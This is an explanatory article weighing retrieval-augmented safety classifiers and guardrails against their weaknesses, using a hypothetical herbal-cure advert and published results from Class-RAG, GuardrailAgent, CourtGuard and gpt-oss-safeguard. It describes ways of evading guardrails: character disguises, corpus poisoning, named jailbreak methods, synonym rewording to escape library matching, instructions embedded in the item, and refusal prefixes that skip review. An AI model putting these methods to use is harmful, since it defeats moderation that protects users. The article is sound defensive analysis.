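# Retrieval-augmented generation in safety-critical classification: defence or vulnerability

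## How a classifier uses retrieved text

A retrieval-augmented classifier searches a collection of texts, the corpus, for material related to the item it is classifying, then uses both the item and the retrieved text to assign a label such as safe or unsafe. The item may be a message, an advert, a factual claim or an action that an AI agent is about to take. The method comes from question answering, where it is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Researchers at companies such as Meta and Xiaohongshu, which runs the RedNotes social platform, have since adapted it to content moderation. Some of these classifiers serve as guardrails, separate models that label the inputs or outputs of a language model as safe or unsafe.

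Supporters hold that a classifier that uses retrieved text is easier to correct and harder to fool, since an operator can change its behaviour by editing texts instead of retraining a model. Critics answer that anyone who can influence the retrieved text can influence the classification, and that even harmless text disturbs it. The strength of each claim depends on how the text reaches the classifier and how the classifier uses it.

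In a hypothetical case, an advert claims that a herbal tablet cures type 2 diabetes. The platform forbids unproven health claims, except for registered medicines. The tablet is not registered, so the correct verdict is unsafe.

### From documents to a prompt

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split the articles in a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces, or chunks, of 100 words each. Searching chunks works better than searching whole documents because a long document covers too many subjects to closely match any single query, and because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

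If one chunk ends with a ban on unproven health claims and the next begins with "unless the product is a registered medicine", a search can return the ban without its exception. Designers reduce this risk by letting neighbouring chunks overlap. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on Indian government regulations and reports the best results for chunks of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that share 32 tokens with their neighbours. With that setting, about 90% of the needed evidence appeared in the first five results, compared with 87% without overlap. *StrucChunk* (2026) instead cuts legal texts at section boundaries, except where a section is very long.

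The system then needs a way to score each chunk against the item. Keyword search counts shared words. Its standard formula is BM25, here in the form that appears in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026):

$$\text{score}(x,d)=\sum_{t\in x}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times word t from item x occurs in chunk d. IDF(t) is larger for rare words, so "diabetes" counts for more than "the". The denominator makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and it lowers the scores of chunks that are longer than average. The designer chooses the constants k₁ and b.

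Dense search compares meanings. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, after training that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the embedding q of the item and the embedding d of the chunk:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

It reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction.

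Whether keyword or dense search works better depends on the material. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer is in a sentence about a "villain". Keyword search has trouble matching the two. On QASPER, a benchmark with questions written by people, keyword search put a correct passage first for only 22.7% of questions, according to *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026). But *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) describes a test in which every pair out of 46 documents is the right answer to some query. The keyword method BM25 gets a nearly perfect score there, and models that give each text a single embedding do far worse. For the herbal advert, dense search is more likely to find a rule that mentions "treating serious medical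 conditions" but not diabetes, while keyword search is more likely to find the tablet's brand name in a register.

In top-k retrieval, the retriever returns the k texts with the highest scores, even when nothing in the corpus is relevant. The value of k is usually small, often between three and five.

The last step pastes the retrieved texts and the item into one prompt. For the advert it might read:

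> Task: decide whether the advert breaks the rules below.
> Rules: Adverts must not make unproven health claims. Registered medicines are exempt.
> Advert: Our herbal tablet cures type 2 diabetes.
> Answer with one word, safe or unsafe.

The next word the model generates is its verdict. In such a prompt, little more than labels and layout separates the rule from the advert, which is one reason the two sides disagree about how safe this method is.

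In symbols, the classifier is

$$y=g(x,R_k(x))$$

where x is the item, R_k(x) the k retrieved texts, g the model and y the verdict. An ordinary classifier is y = g(x). The notation follows She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, who also write out the function that joins item and texts into a prompt; here it is part of g.

The original system did not join all the texts. Lewis and colleagues had their model read the item with one passage z at a time and then added up the results, each weighted by the passage's search score:

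$$P(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

In this sum, a misleading passage can contribute no more than its own weight. A single joined prompt doesn't limit the passage's influence in this way, because the model reads all the passages together and the misleading one may change how it interprets the others. Most of the classifiers in this debate use a joined prompt.

### Four jobs for the same machinery

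The formula does not specify how the retrieved texts are used. In some systems they are labelled examples, drawn from a corpus of past items and their verdicts. A search using the herbal advert might return an old advert for cinnamon capsules that "reverse diabetes", labelled unsafe, and one for a registered insulin pen, labelled safe. The model then classifies the herbal advert by its resemblance to these examples. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) supplies the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reading model with a counting rule, so g counts one vote from each retrieved case that is similar enough to the item, for that case's own label.

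Retrieved text can also come from a library of policy clauses, which the model has to apply to the advert. In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), language models generate arguments about the retrieved clauses before another model makes the decision. A short policy can be supplied whole, without retrieval. The guardrail in *LPG* (2026) receives the full numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of those that the item violates. Retrieval is useful when the rules are too long to supply in full, but it then has to return both the ban and the exception. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system that stores legal texts in chunks of 800 characters, retrieves the three nearest to the text under review, and passes only the first 300 characters of each to the prompt that assigns the label. The model would not receive an exception that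 appears later in a chunk.

The classifier needs evidence, such as clinical studies or the medicines register, to determine whether the tablet works or is a registered medicine, because rules and past verdicts cannot establish either. Lewis and colleagues tested this use of retrieval on FEVER, a collection of claims that a system must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from it. Their retrieval system labelled 72.5% of the claims correctly, compared with 64.0% for the same kind of language model without retrieval. A guardrail uses different labels, so it needs a rule against running refuted health claims before it can treat "refuted" as "unsafe".

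The remaining case is an accident of plumbing. A shop's writing assistant receives a request to write the herbal advert. It fetches five encyclopedia paragraphs on diabetes and herbal medicine for its own use, and the application then sends the request to a guardrail with the paragraphs still attached. They belong to the application's prompt and merely sit in the classifier's input. She and colleagues take the view that a general-purpose guardrail should give the same verdict with them as without them:

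$$g(x)=g(x_{\text{RAG}})$$

where x_RAG is the request with the documents attached. That makes the standard of success the opposite of what it is elsewhere. An operator who adds a new example or a new clause wants the verdict to move, and an encyclopedia paragraph that moves it has done damage.

### What makes the decision safety-critical

A moderation system makes a false negative when it lets a harmful item through and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. If the diabetes advert gets through, a reader may stop taking prescribed medicine, whereas a herbal tea seller whose advert is wrongly blocked loses a day's sales. Classification is safety-critical when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, the system makes a great many decisions, and people check few of them.

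In a hypothetical example, a platform receives a million adverts a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its classifier misses 5% of the harmful adverts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so each day 500 harmful adverts run and 9,900 harmless ones are blocked. Twenty reviewers who each read 300 adverts a day can check 6,000, fewer than the number wrongly blocked, and they have no list of the 500 that the classifier missed.

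Reducing the harm a classifier misses usually increases the safe content it wrongly flags, and vice versa. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail with a strict variant, which labels borderline content unsafe so that it misses less harm, and a permissive variant, which labels it safe so that it blocks less. Lu and colleagues make this trade-off separately for each stored example, setting its similarity threshold by weighing the violations it helps to catch against the safe posts it would wrongly flag. When no retrieved example meets its threshold, the item goes to a human. Chen and colleagues also warn against using their classifier as the sole or final arbiter. A changed verdict that would matter little in a film recommender can therefore do real harm here, particularly if it goes from unsafe to safe.

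### Counting changed verdicts

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when retrieved text is added or altered. For example, if a classifier judges each of 200 adverts once with retrieved text and once without, and 20 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 10%.

Suppose 14 of those 20 went from correct to wrong (negative flips) and the other 6 went from wrong to correct (positive flips). The classifier now gets eight more adverts wrong than before, so its accuracy falls by four percentage points. Researchers can count flips without knowing the correct verdicts, so they can easily do this for thousands of items. They do need the correct verdicts to sort flips into negative and positive, and without that sorting, a 10% flip rate doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

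Attack success rate is the share of targeted items whose verdict changes to the one the attacker wanted. Suppose sellers of herbal cures pick 50 adverts that the classifier blocks, plant documents in the corpus, and get 30 of the adverts through. The attack success rate is 60%. Only the targeted items count, so a high rate can go together with overall accuracy that looks untouched: 30 changed verdicts vanish among a million. A fair test also needs a control. If harmless documents would have flipped 5 of the same 50 adverts to safe, the planted text accounts for a net gain of 25. (Suleymanov and colleagues use the term in a different sense, for attacks that get a harmful answer out of a language model.)

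### Three ways to move a verdict

The retrieved texts depend on both the item x and the corpus D, so the full formula is y = g(x, R_k(x; D)). An outsider can tamper with x or D, and the verdict is sometimes wrong even when nobody has tampered with either.

The seller can try to evade the classifier by altering the item's text, for example by writing "cu res type 2 dia betes". Chen and colleagues tested their classifier against eight such disguises, including inserted spaces, swapped characters and typing errors. Because the item, x, occurs twice in the formula, a disguise changes both the model's input and the search results. Keyword search is particularly vulnerable because "dia betes" no longer matches "diabetes".

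A more patient seller leaves the advert alone and changes the corpus, which is called poisoning. He might publish a fake clinical trial on a website from which the platform collects evidence, or get a few similar adverts into the example library labelled "safe". The planted text must rank among the top k results for the advert and then sway the model. The earlier work that She and colleagues review includes attacks designed to do both.

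Noise is retrieved text that is irrelevant, outdated, incomplete or contradictory without anyone having intended harm. For example, the policy library still holds last year's rule, which had no exception for registered medicines, or the encyclopedia paragraph on herbal remedies is accurate but irrelevant to whether this advert may run. Attack success rate does not apply because there is no attacker and so no targets, and researchers use the flip rate instead. Noise can affect any item for which the search returns unhelpful text, not just fifty chosen adverts, and a retriever that must always return k texts will regularly return such text.

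## The case for retrieval: new labelled examples correct a classifier quickly

Suppose the herbal seller stops writing "cures diabetes" and starts posting invented diary entries by patients who "threw away the insulin". A classifier trained on last year's adverts may have had no similar examples in its training data. Its operator can collect diary adverts, label them, retrain the model and test the new version. If the classifier retrieves examples from a library, the operator can instead add a few labelled diary adverts to that library. Supporters of retrieval argue that only the second method is fast enough when people change their wording every week.

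Chen and colleagues, who built Class-RAG at Meta in 2024, say that a new library entry takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining typically takes several days to weeks. Computing is a small part of the retraining delay, since fine-tuning their own classifier (training an existing model further on new examples) took less than 3.5 hours of GPU time. Most of the work is collecting data, labelling it and trying out versions of the model. Somebody also has to notice and label a new harm before it can be added to the library, and the estimate of minutes to hours doesn't include that time.

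*Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a slower figure. It describes a system that classifies adverts with the help of retrieved examples and enforces new violation patterns in "O(1) days", meaning a constant number of days. This may be the more realistic estimate if it covers the whole process and not just the update. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, Google acknowledged in its 2024 Ads Safety Report that its older models needed vast datasets and so adapted slowly to new threats. But Google's report for 2025 describes a switch to large language models, so some of the gain in speed may come from better models and not from retrieval.

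Guardrails without retrieval seem to do badly on unfamiliar material. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, though Young suspects that the benchmark prompts had leaked into the training data.

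### How Class-RAG scores an item

Class-RAG screens short texts, and Chen and colleagues tested it on requests to image generators. Each library entry holds the text of a past request, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label, which a larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote. Safe and unsafe entries are in separate libraries. For a new item, the system works as follows:

1. An embedding model called DRAGON turns the item into an embedding.
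2. The search measures the straight-line distance from this embedding to the stored ones, and takes the two nearest entries from each library. (If all embeddings have the same length, this gives the same ranking as the cosine.)
3. The system adds the four examples to the prompt, with their labels and explanations.
4. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, reads the prompt and computes how likely each possible next token is. The probability of the token "unsafe" is the item's score.

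With a single library, the four nearest neighbours of the herbal advert might all be unsafe, leaving the model with no example of a permitted medical advert. Separate libraries prevent this, but they also add two unsafe examples to every harmless item.

The first library came from CoPro, a dataset with 61,128 training prompts. Chen and colleagues grouped similar prompts and kept the most central one from each group, which left 7,050 entries. They then trained the model to give its verdict first, followed by the examples it had relied on and its reasons. In use, the model stops after the verdict to save time, so an operator can see which four examples the model was given but not which ones it relied on.

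A score becomes a verdict only when the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{harmful items blocked}}{\text{all items blocked}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful items blocked}}{\text{all harmful items}}$$

A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Chen and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, which summarises all thresholds in one number. A common way to compute it goes down the list of items from the highest score to the lowest and weights each precision P by the recall R gained at that step:

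$$\text{AUPRC}\approx\sum_i (R_i-R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

A classifier scores five adverts, and their order from highest score to lowest is harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmless. If the operator blocks only the first, precision is 1 and recall is ½. To catch the second harmful advert, the operator has to block the top three, which gives a precision of ⅔ and a recall of 1. The AUPRC is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83.

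An AUPRC of 1 means that every harmful item scored higher than every harmless one. Random scores would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test set, so AUPRCs from different test sets are not directly comparable. AUPRC also doesn't measure how much harm gets through at the threshold a platform uses, which the platform needs to know.

### Correcting the classifier for new material

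To test whether new examples correct the classifier, Chen and colleagues used two datasets it had not been trained on. The first, I2P++, combines unsafe image prompts from the I2P collection with captions of ordinary photographs from the COCO collection, and they assumed the captions were safe. The second, Unsafe Diffusion, is more similar to the training data.

With only the old library, Class-RAG scored 0.229 on I2P++. Adding 1,691 examples from the two new datasets raised the score to 0.791 without any change to the model. On Unsafe Diffusion, the score rose from 0.917 to 0.985. The next table gives averages over the original test items and eight disguised versions of them.

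| Examples in the prompt | Library | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| Four | Old entries only | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| Four | Old plus 212 new | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| Four | Old plus 425 new | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| Four | Old plus 850 new | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| Four | Old plus 1,691 new | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| Eight | Old plus 1,691 new | 0.721 | 0.980 |

(One of the paper's tables prints 0.912 where this one has 0.677 for I2P++. The text gives 0.677, and that is also what the nine individual scores average to.)

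The first 212 new entries account for about 60% of the improvement on I2P++, which supports the claim that a few examples can improve a classifier substantially. But Chen and colleagues chose those 212 from thousands of labelled prompts to represent the whole set. When a new scam first appears, an operator has only the examples found so far, and they may all be alike.

The classifier did worse with the four nearest examples from a library that held nothing relevant (second row) than with no examples (first row). Retrieval helped on these datasets only once the library contained relevant examples.

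A more serious problem is that the new library entries and the test items came from the same sources. Chen and colleagues split I2P++ in two, built the new library from one part and tested on the other. In both parts, every unsafe item comes from I2P and every safe one from COCO. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting whether an item reads like a photo caption, without recognising any harm. A better test would take the library's examples of a new harm from one source and the test items from another.

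Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, took more care to prevent a related leak, first dividing the original texts into training and test sets and then keeping every paraphrase in the same set as its original. Two ordinary retrieval pipelines, one commercial and one built from open-source parts, had a recall of only 0.44 on unsafe content, so they missed more than half of it. Adding training examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, varying retrieval more and adjusting thresholds together raised recall to about 0.56, with overall accuracy still around 0.66. A classifier without retrieval behaved similarly. The test set was small, but the result suggests that retrieval alone doesn't make a classifier cautious.

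Later work comes closer to the situation supporters have in mind, where a new attack appears and the operator has to respond. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse to give. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at Peking University, describes a system that stores 50,000 harmful requests together with refusals. The system has no separate classifier. It passes the four most relevant refusals to the model that answers the user, and that model then either answers or refuses.

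For each of three new attacks, 100 examples were added and 100 others were used for testing. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a harmful request and nests it inside another task, drew harmful answers from three undefended models 58.3% of the time on average. A fixed set of example refusals reduced this to 20.3%, and retrieved ones reduced it to 9.7%. For Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024, the corresponding figures were 53.4%, 40.8% and 20.4%. Translating requests into Marathi worked 13.3% of the time without a defence and never against retrieval. In a separate test, the search found the right kind of attack almost every time with only 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key, even among 50,000 other entries.

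Here too, the added examples and the test items came from the same benchmark. This matters less for jailbreaks than for I2P++, because people copy successful jailbreaks from forums and reuse them with different requests. A library of earlier copies is a sensible defence against a copied template, but an attacker who writes something new each time is a harder case.

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested both cases. Their system checks a prompt against a library of known jailbreaks and then against summaries of research papers on attack methods. If the prompt passes, the system also checks the model's answer. When it catches a harmful answer, it adds the prompt to the library. Starting with an empty library and no outside material, the system at first detected 3.3% of jailbreaks. After about 90 adversarial prompts, it detected 80%.

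With only a few examples, it learned fixed-template attacks almost perfectly. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, because each new version has less in common with the stored examples. The feedback also depends on the answer check, which in the full system caught only 15.9% of the successful jailbreaks that had got past the input check, so most of them never reached the library.

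GuardrailAgent, with its libraries filled in advance, detected 93.1% of jailbreaks aimed at one model from the prompt alone, compared with 67.6% for Llama Guard 4, Meta's guardrail, which does not use retrieval. But the libraries already held prompts from the public collection that supplied two of the tested attacks, and summaries of the papers that introduced several others. The 93.1% therefore mostly measures how well the system recognises methods that are already documented.

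### Disguised items

Supporters also say retrieval makes a classifier harder to fool. On the main CoPro test set, Class-RAG and a Llama-3-8B classifier without retrieval both scored 1.000 on undisguised items. With the eight disguises included, Class-RAG averaged 0.938 and the other model 0.908. The biggest gain was on look-alike characters, where retrieval raised the score from 0.697 to 0.805.

On a second CoPro test set, which was less like the training data, the averages were 0.920 and 0.915. Class-RAG did worse than the model without retrieval when the disguise merged or split words. When Chen and colleagues replaced DRAGON with another embedding model, the average fell to 0.901, below that of the model without retrieval.

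Even the small advantage may not come from retrieval. The comparison model received a list of harm categories instead of examples and was trained without written reasons. On I2P++, Class-RAG without any examples averages 0.303, compared with 0.141 for the comparison model, so the difference in training accounts for some of the gap.

Disguising the text can make the search retrieve irrelevant examples. In one prompt printed in the Class-RAG paper, the item describes a clock tower behind a building, with spaces inserted in the middle of words. The four retrieved examples are about two old men, a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. Disguises also undo part of a correction. With all the new entries in the library, punctuation inside words still lowered the I2P++ score from 0.791 to 0.318.

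These are weak results for a system that its makers present as more robust, but guardrail models without retrieval are brittle too. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 of them on 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, then by far the most downloaded guardrail, missed only one of the unsafe prompts in their original form. It missed 20 when each keyword contained one typo, of whichever kind worked best for that prompt, and 32 when the researchers rewrote the prompts with euphemisms and hints. A single extra token, found by an automated search, fooled the 15 models 44.5% of the time on average.

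Typos hardly affected how well IBM's Granite Guardian models detected unsafe prompts, but they made one of the models wrongly flag many safe ones. Its false alarms rose from 3 to 62 out of 100 safe prompts when Bassani and Sanchez replaced a letter in each keyword with its neighbour on the keyboard. The model had apparently learned to treat bad spelling as a sign of harm. Retrieval could in principle avoid this by supplying misspelt examples labelled "safe", but Bassani and Sanchez did not test it. The Class-RAG experiments used different prompts and a different measure, so the two sets of results do not show which kind of classifier handles typos better.

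The eight disguises in the Class-RAG tests are also generic. Someone who knows that a classifier compares items with a library would reword the advert until it no longer resembled any unsafe entry. Chang and colleagues tried this on their own system, using a language model to replace words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, until a jailbreak no longer matched the library. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 (16.1%) stopped matching, but only 48 (3.3%) also got past the second input check, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. With the original wording, 4.9% had produced harmful answers, so rewording evidently damaged many of the jailbreaks.

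This result is encouraging for supporters of retrieval because it comes from the only test here aimed at the retriever. But much of the protection came from the second check, and the attacker was trying to escape only the first. Class-RAG has no such second check. A seller can also reword an advert more freely than an attacker can reword a jailbreak, because an advert only has to persuade a human reader, while a jailbreak has to work on a machine.

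### False alarms and bad entries

A library that grows quickly can also accumulate mistakes. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. At a rate of 1.6%, the imaginary platform would wrongly block 15,840 adverts a day, more than twice as many as its reviewers can read, compared with 990 at 0.1%.

Some of these false alarms arise because GuardrailAgent fills its library automatically from popular public datasets whose titles mention jailbreaks. A request for a debugging exercise for interns matched a stored prompt that asks the model to act as a coding mentor, and a request for a day's sightseeing in Rome matched one about planning a trip. Chang and colleagues describe these as conservative matches, but the stored prompts look as harmless as the requests and seem to be in the library only because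 they were in a dataset of jailbreaks.

Class-RAG's library has similar faults. In one printed prompt, a sentence about a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel is labelled unsafe, while one about a surgeon's "confident hand" doing much the same is labelled safe. The classifier is expected to label a third, nearly identical sentence unsafe. A perfect AUPRC on such data means that the classifier reproduces the labels, including those that make little sense. In another prompt, an error message replaces the explanation of a label. An operator can at least find and delete such an entry, which is much easier than removing what a trained model has learned from a bad example.

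Safety Context Retrieval may cause false alarms that its evaluation would not detect. Chen, Wei and colleagues checked for side effects on programming tasks, school mathematics and general knowledge, and average scores changed little. But refusals in the prompt are more likely to cause false alarms when a harmless request sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and those three benchmarks do not test such requests.

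The resources needed to run these systems vary a good deal. Class-RAG generates a single token per item. GuardrailAgent's input check takes 6.8 seconds and costs about $0.006 per prompt, or $6,000 a day for a million adverts a day. The retrieval model in Safety Context Retrieval needs 29 GB of graphics memory, nearly as much as the model it protects.

Adding entries may also work better for catching missed harm than for stopping false alarms. In a test with reversed labels, Chen and colleagues found that Class-RAG followed unsafe examples far more readily than safe ones. A platform that has wrongly blocked an advert for a registered insulin pen can add it to the safe library within minutes, but the classifier may keep blocking similar adverts.

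## The case for retrieval: rules can be changed without retraining

Stored examples express an exemption only indirectly. If a classifier keeps blocking adverts for insulin pens, its operator can keep adding permitted adverts to the library, or can give the classifier one sentence that exempts registered medicines. Some supporters of retrieval therefore argue that safety rules belong in documents the classifier reads when it makes a decision, rather than in model weights.

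OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) identifies a flaw in the usual method, which is that a classifier trained on labelled examples never receives the policy behind the labels and has to infer it. Suleymanov and colleagues imagine a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnoses. A guardrail that has learned to block medical advice may keep blocking both, however clearly the company's written policy distinguishes them.

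A classifier that reads rules can also cite them. If the herbal seller learns that his advert broke rule 4.2, he can look up the rule and argue that an exemption applies, which he couldn't do with only a score of 0.93. An auditor can collect every verdict that cites rule 4.2 and check whether they are consistent. A lawyer can review the policy without knowing how the model works. All of this assumes that the cited rule really led to the verdict.

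### The whole policy in the prompt

The simplest way to change rules without retraining is to give the model the policy along with each item, which requires no retrieval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions, works this way and returns a label with its reasoning. OpenAI trained it to apply whatever policy the operator supplies, so a revised policy takes effect with the next item.

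OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and four to six short borderline examples. The operator can give each rule an identifier and require the model to return it with the verdict. For the herbal advert, the output might be "violation: 1, rule: H2", followed by a sentence of explanation.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which gpt-oss-safeguard received several policies at once and had to label each item under all of them. The larger version labelled 46.3% of items correctly under every policy, and the smaller one 43.6%. The general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the two models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 32%. The scores look low because a mistake on any one policy fails the whole item. With ten policies and independent errors, for instance, 46.3% would correspond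 to about 93% accuracy on each policy.

OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, which scored 52.2% on the same test. When OpenAI launches a product, it often starts with a strict policy and relaxes it as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing. To limit this use, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to flag content for Safety Reasoner, so Safety Reasoner never examines anything they miss.

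OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given, so an auditor who reads "violates H2" should check what H2 says.

Another weakness is that the item being classified may contain its own instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user message could make the model write "access granted" when the system message forbade it unless a secret condition held. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it came from. The test used a chat setting, for which gpt-oss-safeguard is not intended. But in normal use the policy also goes in the system message and the advert in the user message, so a seller could put similar instructions in an advert.

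Retrieval becomes useful when a platform's rules are too long to work well in a single prompt. OpenAI found in early testing that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy. A platform with 40 policies of 500 tokens each would have 20,000 tokens of rules, most of them irrelevant to classifying a herbal tablet.

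### CourtGuard: an argument over retrieved clauses

CourtGuard, which Suleymanov and colleagues published in February 2026, retrieves clauses and has language models argue about them. It was built to judge a model's response to a user, so in a hypothetical case the shop's writing assistant has just produced the herbal advert:

1. The system embeds the request and the advert together and retrieves the three most similar policy chunks, each up to 1,024 characters long. Suppose they contain the ban on unproven health claims, the exemption for registered medicines and an irrelevant clause about discounts.
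2. An "attacker", here the model that argues against the response, points to the ban and adds that a reader might stop taking insulin.
3. A "defender" replies that the exemption may apply and that most readers would ask a doctor first.
4. In a second round, the attacker objects that the advert mentions no registration, and the defender answers.
5. A judge reads the clauses and the debate and gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for how seriously the response breaks the policy (the regulatory score) and one for how much harm it makes possible (the practical score).

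If the judge gives 3 for the violation and 2 for the harm, the total is 5 and the verdict is unsafe. The judge doesn't choose the verdict freely, because a fixed rule derives it from the total:

| | Practical score 1 | Practical score 2 | Practical score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulatory score 1** | 2, safe | 3, safe | 4, borderline |
| **Regulatory score 2** | 3, safe | 4, borderline | 5, unsafe |
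| **Regulatory score 3** | 4, borderline | 5, unsafe | 6, unsafe |

If the judge accepted the defender's point about registration and lowered the regulatory score to 2, the advert would be borderline. Neither side can settle that point without the medicines register.

The table also limits how much an operator can change by editing the policy. A clear violation that does little practical harm scores 3 + 1, which is only borderline. If a platform banned all adverts for herbal products, CourtGuard could not label an honest advert for peppermint tea unsafe unless the judge also rated it as posing some practical danger. The operator would have to change the scoring as well as the rule.

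To save money, CourtGuard skips the debate and returns "safe" when a response contains a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist". This shortcut looks risky because Suleymanov and colleagues themselves describe responses that open with a refusal and then give the harmful instructions. Such a response never reaches the judge if its opening matches one of the stored phrases.

### Benchmark results

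Suleymanov and colleagues tested CourtGuard on 1,785 items from eight benchmarks, with either GPT-OSS-20B or Llama-3-70B in all three roles. They compared it with WildGuard, a guardrail trained on labelled examples, and with general-purpose models that judge safety without any policy text. In the next table, a reasoning judge is a single model that explains its score, and a voting judge combines three such opinions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

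$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Accuracy and F1 are averages over the eight benchmarks, and the last two columns count errors over all items together.

| System | Policy text | Accuracy | F1 | Harmful items missed (of 817) | Harmless items flagged (of 968) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CourtGuard, GPT-OSS-20B | Retrieved | 0.87 | 0.86 | 113 | 145 |
| CourtGuard, Llama-3-70B | Retrieved | 0.86 | 0.84 | 197 | 62 |
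| WildGuard | None | 0.86 | 0.84 | 96 | 190 |
| Voting judge, Llama-3-70B | None | 0.86 | 0.84 | 184 | 72 |
| Reasoning judge, Llama-3-70B | None | 0.86 | 0.84 | 160 | 107 |
| Reasoning judge, GPT-OSS-20B | None | 0.85 | 0.82 | 133 | 159 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Whole policy | 0.82 | 0.78 | 258 | 80 |

CourtGuard has the best averages, but its lead is small. With GPT-OSS-20B, it gets 34 more items right than the reasoning judge using the same model, or about 2% of the total. With Llama-3-70B, the difference is 8 items. Over all items, the voting judge gets two more right than the better version of CourtGuard. Of the systems in the table, WildGuard misses the fewest harmful items, which may matter more to a platform than average accuracy, but it also flags the most harmless ones.

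Some of the benchmark labels are questionable. In JailJudge, one of the eight, an answer that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes is labelled "safe". CourtGuard classified it as unsafe under a rule against false information, and this sensible verdict was counted as an error. Suleymanov and colleagues had three people review such disagreements and changed a label only when all three sided with CourtGuard. On the corrected labels, CourtGuard's accuracy rises to 0.92, compared with 0.90 for WildGuard. But the review could only raise CourtGuard's score, so the wider lead is weak evidence.

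### What the retrieved policy adds

Suleymanov and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval by also running the debate without any policy text, a version they call "No-RAG". They report accuracy on three of the main benchmarks (a fourth contains only 50 harmful items, and every version caught nearly all of them). The next table also includes the reasoning judges from the main comparison, whose results the paper gives to two decimal places.

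| Model | Set-up | JailJudge | WildGuard benchmark | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Debate, no policy | 0.817 | 0.863 | 0.781 |
| | Debate, MLCommons policy | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| | Debate, MLCommons and OpenAI policies | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
| | Reasoning judge, no policy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-70B | Debate, no policy | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.819 |
| | Debate, MLCommons policy | 0.823 | 0.849 | 0.824 |
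| | Debate, MLCommons and OpenAI policies | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.857 |
| | Reasoning judge, no policy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Retrieval added between 1 and 7 percentage points when the corpus contained both policies. When the corpus contained only the policy of MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks, retrieval made little difference to GPT-OSS-20B and lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-70B on two of the three benchmarks.

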